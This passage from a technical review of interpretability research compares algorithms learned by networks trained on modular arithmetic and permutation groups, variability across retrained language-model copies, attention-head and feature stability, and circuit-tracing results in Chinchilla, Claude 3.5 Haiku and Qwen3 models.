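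They then trained MLPs and one-layer transformers on seven groups, including addition mod 113 and mod 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and shuffles of five cards (S5) and six cards, with four seeds each. Every network seemed to use the proposed method, but the representations they learned varied. Across 50 seeds on S5, networks most often learned two representations, usually sign and standard. Some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

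Chughtai and colleagues saw this as evidence against strong universality, because networks with the same design and training data learned different features. The result supported weak universality, because all the features came from a known list of representations. This version of the weak claim is testable, since a network could have learned features that matched no representation. But a researcher who studied only the first network would have seen only two of the six possible circuits.

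### The Clock and the Pizza

Even for modular addition, networks may not all use the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. A transformer with normal attention seemed to add angles, a method they called the Clock algorithm. Another, with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally, seemed to use a different method, which they called the Pizza.

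The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 o'clock. Their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or "pizza slice", a midpoint is closest to. The two methods give different scores:

Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

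Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/n. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network cannot distinguish these sums using that circle alone. It compensates by using several circles. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

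When Zhong and colleagues examined each of these three circles separately, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch between the methods, though some networks seemed to use both.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. The researchers downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and trained hundreds of new ones. They grouped neurons by frequency and plotted the inputs to each group. In both kinds of network, the points formed a flat disc, as we would expect from midpoints. The angle sum that defines the Clock did not appear at this stage.

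This is good evidence that the networks share an intermediate step, but they differ in how much the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the two inputs. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none), Zhong and colleagues had measured 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

### Matrices or cosets?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiments on shuffles of five and six cards. Unlike Chughtai's team, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simple case of the sign representation. Instead, the neurons seemed to detect cosets. The shuffles in S5 that leave card 5 in place form a smaller group. Following each of them with the same extra shuffle gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that move card 5 to position 1.

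Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles in a row move card 5 to position 1. This happens only if the first shuffle moves card 5 to some position k and the second moves the card at position k to position 1. The neuron can assign a number to each possibility:

| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves card 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card at k to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

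The neuron adds one number from each row. The sum is zero if the positions match and nonzero otherwise. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The 25 combinations of card and position together identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Across 228 networks, the activity of over 99% of neurons depended at least partly on cosets. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for paired neurons, made the networks' predictions even better. The matrix account does not predict this. Stander and colleagues also argued that the logits of a network that counts shared cosets will correlate with the traces in Chughtai and colleagues' formula, so the correlation does not show that a network multiplies matrices.

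Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were incomplete. In their account, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors, and the network has neurons for every pair of those vectors. This also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S5 more often than another representation of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The likely reason is that the standard representation needs as few as 25 neurons and the other needs at least 100.

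To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 networks trained on S5. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but 0% for about half. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee departed from the proposed circuit. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof method may underestimate a network's accuracy.

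### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all of these networks follow one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

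In addition mod 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, and these numbers form a coset. Addition mod 67 has no such cosets because 67 is prime. There, a neuron with frequency 11 responds most strongly to a set of numbers, and its responses to them are similar but not identical. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each neuron's response is a clue to the answer, and the network combines clues from several frequencies to find it.

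They also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies, m, are enough for the right answer to lead every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this gives 5 frequencies when n is 59 and 9 when n is 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

To test the theory, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Accuracy usually stayed the same, although the later layers of transformers required more complicated waves. This is strong evidence that the networks have something in common. The claim about approximate cosets adds less, because the definition is broad enough to include any neuron with a wave-like response. They had first expected exact cosets and broadened the definition when many frequencies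 didn't fit.

Whether two networks match therefore depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza networks are the same at the level of this algorithm, but even two Pizza networks can use different frequencies.

All of Wu and colleagues' networks had neurons that fitted both the representation and coset descriptions, but only about half of the networks fitted the more detailed circuit. Stander and colleagues found that neurons detecting cosets of the same subgroup were sometimes associated with different representations in different training runs. These would be different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' method but the same circuit under the coset account.

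The higher-level claim is also less useful for predicting what a particular network has learned. A researcher can use it to know to look for several wave-like clues, but not to predict their frequencies or how the network combines them. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on other groups, but they have not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and shuffles.

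### Wider and deeper networks

Chughtai and colleagues repeated their S5 experiment with 32 to 256 hidden neurons. Smaller networks often failed to learn the general rule, but among the networks that learned it, width had no noticeable effect on which representations they learned. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, however, wider transformers needed a higher attention setting to learn the Clock instead of the Pizza, so two networks with the same setting could learn different algorithms just because one was wider.

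Depth may matter more. In Zhong and colleagues' study, only 34% of successful one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict standard for a circular embedding, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how these networks added. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular embeddings as a robust finding across studies of modular addition.

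McCracken and colleagues found that an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every possible frequency (29 for addition mod 59). Adding another hidden layer or learned embeddings reduced the number to a handful, and they do not know why.

### What does not carry over to language models

A network trained on S5 has one task and only 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues trained theirs on 40% of these inputs for 250,000 passes, with a penalty on large weights. Arithmetic appears only occasionally in a language model's training text, and the model uses the same components for many other tasks.

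A large language model can solve a modular addition problem differently from a small network trained on such problems. For example, a small network trained on questions like "What month is six months after August?" might place the months on a circle of 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama instead uses its ordinary base-10 addition. The same 28 MLP neurons compute the sums for months, weekdays and hours, using waves with several periods, including 2, 5 and 10.

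Some of the mechanism seems to carry over to language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a Clock-like method in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The paper suggests that representing numbers on circles makes addition less sensitive to small errors than representing them on a single line. Tokenization may also encourage circular representations. Fu and colleagues point out that when a model writes a long number in three-digit tokens, each token requires a sum mod 1,000, so ordinary addition includes modular addition.

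Researchers who study language models also lack a complete list of possible solutions like the one mathematicians have for S5, so they have to find the alternatives by studying many models. Chughtai and colleagues suggest starting by looking for the indirect-object circuit in MultiBERT, a set of language models trained with different seeds.

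## Retrained copies of one language model

Copies of one model trained with different seeds can vary widely, so researchers need to know how much they vary before attributing a difference between two models to their size.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that, at one stage of training, Pythia 160M does worse than guessing on a two-way choice in prompts that repeat a name. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine copies of the model, but its lowest point was 14.7% in one copy and 36.3% in another. Even among copies that differed only in the order of their training data, the lowest point ranged from 19.3% to 36.3%. A researcher who compared one copy of Pythia 160M with one copy of a larger model could therefore easily mistake a 15-point gap for an effect of size.

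Training can also fail for some copies. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a model based on GPT-2 small, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 19.0 to 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The failed copies scored higher on a measure of how well a neuron's weights reveal the inputs that drive it, so a researcher who picked the copy that was easiest to interpret might have picked a failed one.

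How much the copies vary also depends on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that copies gave to the next token. The copies' predictions became more alike early in training, then moved apart, and then, except in smaller models, slowly became more alike again. This last change was faster in larger models. Researchers therefore need retrained copies at every size they compare.

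### Matching attention heads between copies

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently attention heads recur across retrained copies of a model. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models, from 2 layers and 7 million parameters to 12 layers and 124 million. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 configurations, which covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two optimizers. The other two configurations were GPT-2 small with each optimizer, and they trained only five copies of each.

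To score a head, they first run two copies on the same text and list all of the head's attention weights. Suppose the text is "red lamp seven", and we want to match a head from the first copy with one of two heads in the same layer of the second:

| Head | red → red | lamp → red | lamp → lamp | seven → red | seven → lamp | seven → seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
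| Second copy, head 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second copy, head 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The head in the first copy attends mostly to the previous token, as does head 1 in the second copy. Head 2 attends mostly to the current token. The researchers compare two lists of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

This gives 2.33 / (1.575 × 1.490) = 0.99 for head 1 and 1.35 / (1.575 × 1.575) = 0.54 for head 2.

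The remaining steps are:

1. Average each pair's similarity over 100 prompts. Suppose this gives 0.90 for head 1 and 0.55 for head 2.
2. Keep only the best match in the layer, which is 0.90.
3. Repeat this with every other copy and average the results. If the best matches in two more copies are 0.80 and 0.70, the head's stability is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.80.

Because the method searches the whole layer, it doesn't matter that matching heads have different indices.

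### Less agreement in the middle layers

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network. When Bali and colleagues compared each head with heads in every layer of the other copy, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out over neighbouring layers.

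The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with model depth, especially in the 8- and 12-layer models. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models can be compared fairly directly because they trained on the same 2 billion tokens. The 12-layer models are harder to compare with them because they were also wider and trained on 9 billion tokens from a different dataset.

Unstable heads would matter less for circuit research if removing them barely affected the model. Bali and colleagues tested this by ablating one head at a time and measuring how much perplexity rose. In deeper layers, ablating an unstable head tended to raise perplexity more than ablating a stable head in the same layer. The evidence is weak because the correlations were small and noisy, and each came from only the 8, 12 or 16 heads in a single layer of one copy.

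The results on training are more convincing. Half of the configurations used the Adam optimizer without weight decay, and the other half used AdamW with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, while barely changing perplexity. No other training settings differed in the models with up to 8 layers, but in the 12-layer pair the AdamW version also had twice the learning rate.

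Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights make heads less stable. In 25 of the 26 configurations, layers with larger query weights tended to have lower stability scores. But eight of those configurations had only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the 18 deeper configurations, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Whatever the explanation, two models of different sizes could have different heads partly because their developers chose different amounts of weight decay.

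### What the stability score can miss

The score compares heads' attention patterns but not their outputs. This is a particular problem when heads attend mostly to the first token. In a retrained GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output from the first token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the first token outputs almost nothing.

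Suppose two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and 0.1 on a later token, but not the same later token. The cosine similarity of their attention patterns is 0.99. But with a ratio like the one in GPT-2 Medium, the later token would contribute about twice as much as the first token to each head's output, so the two heads would do different things.

Taking the best match also raises the score. If each candidate had a 10% chance of closely resembling a head by luck, at least one would do so 57% of the time in a layer with 8 heads and 81% of the time in a layer with 16. Larger models usually have more heads per layer, so they could seem more stable for this reason alone. Two heads in one copy can also match the same head in another, so a high score doesn't mean the heads correspond one to one.

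The first token can attend only to itself, so that attention weight is the same in every head. This automatic agreement is partly why two very different heads in the example scored 0.54, and it may also help explain why scores fell as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

Some of the dip in the middle layers could have a similar cause. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more varied. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them will have a good match in another copy. Subtracting a head's score with a typical candidate from its best score would help check for this.

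A type of head can recur across models even if its stability score is low. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are about two-thirds of the way through the network, where Bali and colleagues found low stability, yet Tigges and colleagues found heads with the same role in several sizes of Pythia. Heads can do the same job on one task while attending differently on ordinary text.

### Few neurons recur

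Gurnee and colleagues did subtract a baseline when they looked for matching neurons in five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in every other copy, using 100 million tokens of text. They then mixed the neurons in each layer at random and searched again:

excess correlation = average over copies of (best match − best match after mixing)

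Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 4.16% of neurons qualified in GPT-2 small and 1.23% in GPT-2 medium. These figures don't establish that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, because the share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. The researchers left the effect of size as an open question.

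The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. Three-quarters of the way through, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. The share passing 0.5 rose from 4.7% to 5.7% between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, and more than 80% of the neurons that passed it at one checkpoint still did at the next.

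Nandan and colleagues also report that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the non-universal ones had little effect. Removing universal neurons did the most damage in the first layer, where it could affect every later layer. The small effect of removing non-universal neurons is surprising, because they make up about 95% of the total, and it needs independent confirmation.

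Broader patterns recur much more reliably. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote a particular group of tokens, such as years, became more common in the second half of the network, and neurons that suppress such groups became much more common at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four copies of a small model had very similar large-scale structure but differed in detail. A researcher could use such patterns to predict what kinds of neuron a larger model has at a given depth, but not to find a particular neuron.

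### The same features, rotated

Two copies could also represent the same features in different directions of the residual stream. Suppose one copy represents "French" as (1, 0) and "plural" as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Rotating the first pair by 90° gives the second. If the weights of every component that reads from or writes to the stream are rotated to match, the model's outputs stay the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works in standard transformers once some scaling terms are merged into the neighbouring weights.

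*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that retrained copies of a model differ mainly by a rotation of their activations. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine copies of Pythia 70M and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. In most layers, the reconstructions were less accurate than always predicting the average activation.

McCann then ran two copies on the same text and found the rotation R that best aligned their activations, A₁ and A₂:

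R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

After this single rotation, the reconstruction scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, which suggests that separately trained copies do not end up with the same directions.

Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann also studied a tiny two-layer transformer that tracks brackets, where the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and overall spread as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore much of the score just by lining up the directions in which activations vary most.

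A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia 70M, the average correlation ranged across layers from 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards. This supports a partial version of the claim, that the copies share some features up to a rotation but differ in others.

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each copy and found that, before any rotation, at least 99% of features in the intermediate layers had a close match in direction. This is puzzling because a random rotation should have left those directions almost unrelated. The features may have matched because the autoencoders started with the same random weights and changed little.

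Other work has found that separately trained autoencoders often learn different features even from the same model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of features had a unique close match when only the autoencoder's seed changed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that individual features may not recur even though groups of them cover the same small part of the activation space. They also found that the features that do recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations. Comparing features between copies therefore requires a second baseline, the difference between two autoencoders trained on the same copy.

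Theus and colleagues also found evidence for rotation in the weights. Averaging the weights of two copies usually produces a bad model, because the matching parts are in different places. At points between the weights of two small GPT-2-style models, the loss was as much as 4.35 above the average loss of the originals. Reordering one copy's parts reduced this gap to 1.58, and also allowing the residual stream to rotate reduced it to 0.41. Neither change affects what the copy computes, so the two models were more alike than they appeared from their raw weights. The match still wasn't exact, and the researchers had tuned the alignment to lower the combined model's loss.

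### Stable streams and unstable heads

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a copy's activations are for each pair of prompts, then compares these similarities between copies. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so two copies whose activations differ only by a rotation get a perfect score.

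Rotation alone cannot explain the unstable heads. If two copies differed only by a rotation, their queries and keys would still match in the same way, so every head in one copy would have a counterpart in the other with an identical attention pattern. The copies must also distribute computations differently among their heads.

For example, suppose a layer needs to add (4, 2) to the residual stream. In one copy, a head that attends to a noun writes (4, 0) and a head that attends to a verb writes (0, 2). In another copy, two heads each attend to both words and write (3, 1) and (1, 1). The totals are the same, but none of the heads match. If the second copy's stream is also rotated by 90°, its total becomes (−2, 4). A direct comparison of the numbers would show no similarity, but the rotation wouldn't affect CKA.

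This would make the copies similar in what they represent but different in how they implement it. In McCann's bracket model, the effects of ablating each component correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between aligned copies, even though the copies shared their input and output weights. Their other weights did not line up either. In a larger model, it could therefore be better to look for a feature in the residual stream than for a particular head.

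The evidence that streams are more stable than heads is weakened by the use of different measures, because Bali and colleagues used CKA for the stream and cosine similarity for the heads. A CKA score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean more agreement than a cosine similarity of 0.8. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the CKA score expected by chance can vary between models. Correcting for this in the LLaMA-1 family of language models changed a positive trend with model size to a negative one. Applying CKA to individual heads' outputs, with the same correction, would be a fairer comparison.

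### How many copies are enough?

Shi and colleagues would want 29 pairs of copies to agree, with no copy in more than one pair, before calling the agreement reliable. If two copies had only a 90% chance of sharing a circuit, all five of five pairs would agree 59% of the time, but all 29 of 29 pairs would agree only about 5% of the time. Fewer pairs can still show that agreement is unreliable, because a few failures are enough.

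Most studies have far fewer copies. The PolyPythias collection has ten runs of each size, which make five separate pairs. Trott's study of previous-token heads used nine copies per size, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine copies of Pythia 14M in one check. Nine copies make four separate pairs. Bali and colleagues' shallower models make 25 pairs, but their 12-layer models make only two.

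Bali and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of heads from all their configurations, based on how each head's output varied between prompts. They did not match individual heads between models of different sizes, but heads at a similar relative depth appeared close together on the map, even when their models had different numbers of layers. This suggests that researchers comparing two sizes should start at the same relative depth, although a two-dimensional map can hide many differences.

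Training dozens of copies of a large model would be very expensive, so researchers may have to use smaller models to estimate how much copies normally vary. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that copies of larger models agree more in their predictions. If the same is true of their circuits, an estimate from small models could be too high, and researchers might dismiss a real effect of size as chance.

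## Circuits and features in large production models

A year after Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, researchers at Google DeepMind applied the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from high school biology to accounting. The model reads a question and four answers labelled A to D, then has to output a letter. The study looked at how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter, not at how it knows the facts.

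Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do this multiple-choice task. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. The smaller models also failed a version that required no factual knowledge. The study therefore tests whether the methods work on a large model, but it can't show that a circuit recurs across sizes, because the smaller models have no working circuit to compare.

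Lieberum and colleagues first measured how much each component directly favours the right letter. If c(X) is the amount a component adds to the logit for letter X, and the right answer is B, its net contribution is:

net(B) = c(B) − [c(A) + c(B) + c(C) + c(D)] / 4

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" (Lieberum et al., 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It calculated each attention head and MLP's net contribution, which is the amount the component adds to the correct letter's logit minus the average amount it adds across all four letters. If the correct answer is B, a head that adds 2 to B and 1 to each of the other letters has a net contribution of 0.75. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then ran the model on one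 question and copied in the outputs of these 45 components from a question with a different answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question.

Attention patterns suggested how some of the heads work together:

1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer, such as "1945".
2. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the letter in front of that answer, and raise its logit.
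3. "Amplification" heads in later layers seem to strengthen the result.

Other heads attended about equally to all four letters, or mostly to one particular letter whether or not it was right.

Chinchilla's heads attend to the letters themselves. A mechanism more like an induction circuit, which one might have expected, would copy each letter to the position of its answer and later retrieve it from there. Each letter comes before its answer, so the letter's position can't contain any information about the text that follows. Lieberum and colleagues think the model probably identifies the right answer first and then looks up its letter, although they did not confirm every step.

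The heads' roles are similar to those that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, where content gatherers direct the heads that copy a color. This is some evidence that large and small models choose between listed options in a similar way. But the tasks were different, and the similarity is between roles that researchers inferred separately in each model.

### A head's job is not the same as its meaning

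Lieberum and colleagues then investigated what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective on ordinary MMLU questions. In the compressed space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron.

The researchers guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list, so that the query might mean "the second item". If so, the same dimensions should work with other labels. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, even the intact model did badly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference. The heads appear to combine a partly general representation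 of list position with something specific to the letters A to D.

So the standard methods could find the heads in a model of this size, but the explanation of what the heads represent covered only part of their behaviour. The account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is also incomplete, so scale is not the only reason for this.

### From heads to features

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units for describing a circuit because each can have several unrelated functions. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features that are meant to each correspond to one concept.

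Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder, which is itself a small neural network, computes a longer vector of features f and uses them to reconstruct x:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)

x̂ = W_dec · f

Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalising feature activity, so only a few features are active on any given token. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in the original activation space. In Pythia 160M, for example, an autoencoder might convert 768 activations into 24,576 features.

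A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and calculate how one feature affects another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

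ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k → l) · a(k), summing over layers k up to l

Here a(k) is the set of features read at layer k, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output at layer l. If a model keeps the same information active through ten layers, a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature instead of ten.

The researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the model arrived at a particular token:

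1. They run the model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which they then hold fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The output is then identical to the original model's.
3. They calculate the effect of each active feature on later features and on the output.
4. They remove the less influential nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the influence on the output.
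5. They group features with related meanings by hand, then change those features in the original model to check that the effects match the graph.

The effect in the third step is:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to the "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of "say Austin". This multiplication works only because the attention patterns are fixed, which is also the method's main weakness.

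### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Anthropic's researchers developed the *Circuit Tracing* method on an 18-layer research model, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024. Their transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate Texas step affects the answer.

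Most of the paper is about Haiku alone, but two results, the first on addition, compare it with a smaller model. To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92, and another to work out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise families of addition features in the 18-layer model. The smaller model got 98.6% of the problems right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

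This is fairly good evidence that the two models add in a similar way, since the features form a recognisable set and addition is easy to test on every pair of numbers. But the same company made both models, and the researchers compared types of feature instead of matching the connections between features.

The second comparison suggests that size changes how models represent meaning. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and measured the share of active features that each paragraph had in common with its translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but the result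 means that a feature found in a small model could be active in only one language while its closest counterpart in a larger model is active in several.

Some findings also resemble earlier ones in small models. In Haiku's middle layers, certain features become active just before the model gives an antonym, and Lindsey and colleagues compare them to function vectors. When they replaced these features with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well. They also often saw late-layer features that lower the probability of the most likely next token. These features resemble the suppression neurons Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia. These similarities are in function, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the mechanisms match.

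### What attribution graphs leave out

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model computes.

The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", as a model with induction heads would. The graph shows that the first "Sally" promotes the second, but it doesn't show how the model finds the first "Sally" by matching the word before it. The researchers acknowledge that older methods explained this better in two-layer models.

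Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Haiku correctly chooses "B", the graph traces the answer to features that detect text following "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified B as the right answer. Further work found three features that are active on correct answers and strongly affect the choice, but the rest of the mechanism is conjecture. Attribution graphs are therefore poorly suited to checking whether Haiku has the induction circuit from small models or the answer-choosing circuit from Chinchilla.

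### Planning a rhyme

Haiku's most widely tested circuit writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording of the whole line so that it could end in "habit". In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

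In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes the model to produce that word and influences the words leading up to it.

The first test used an easy case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should choose "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and removing its "accountant" features made it worse at this. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but multiplying the activity of their planning features by five greatly improved their answers. These models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

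On couplets, however, the Qwen3 models mostly differed from Haiku. They wrote much of the second line without a particular ending, then, near the end, attended back to the first line to retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search for rhyming features missed some of them, so the result is not conclusive evidence that the models don't plan.

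Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines with two different rhymes, then added it to the activations at the end of the first line. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed the next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

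Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line was written to lead up to that word. They call this kind of planning universal.

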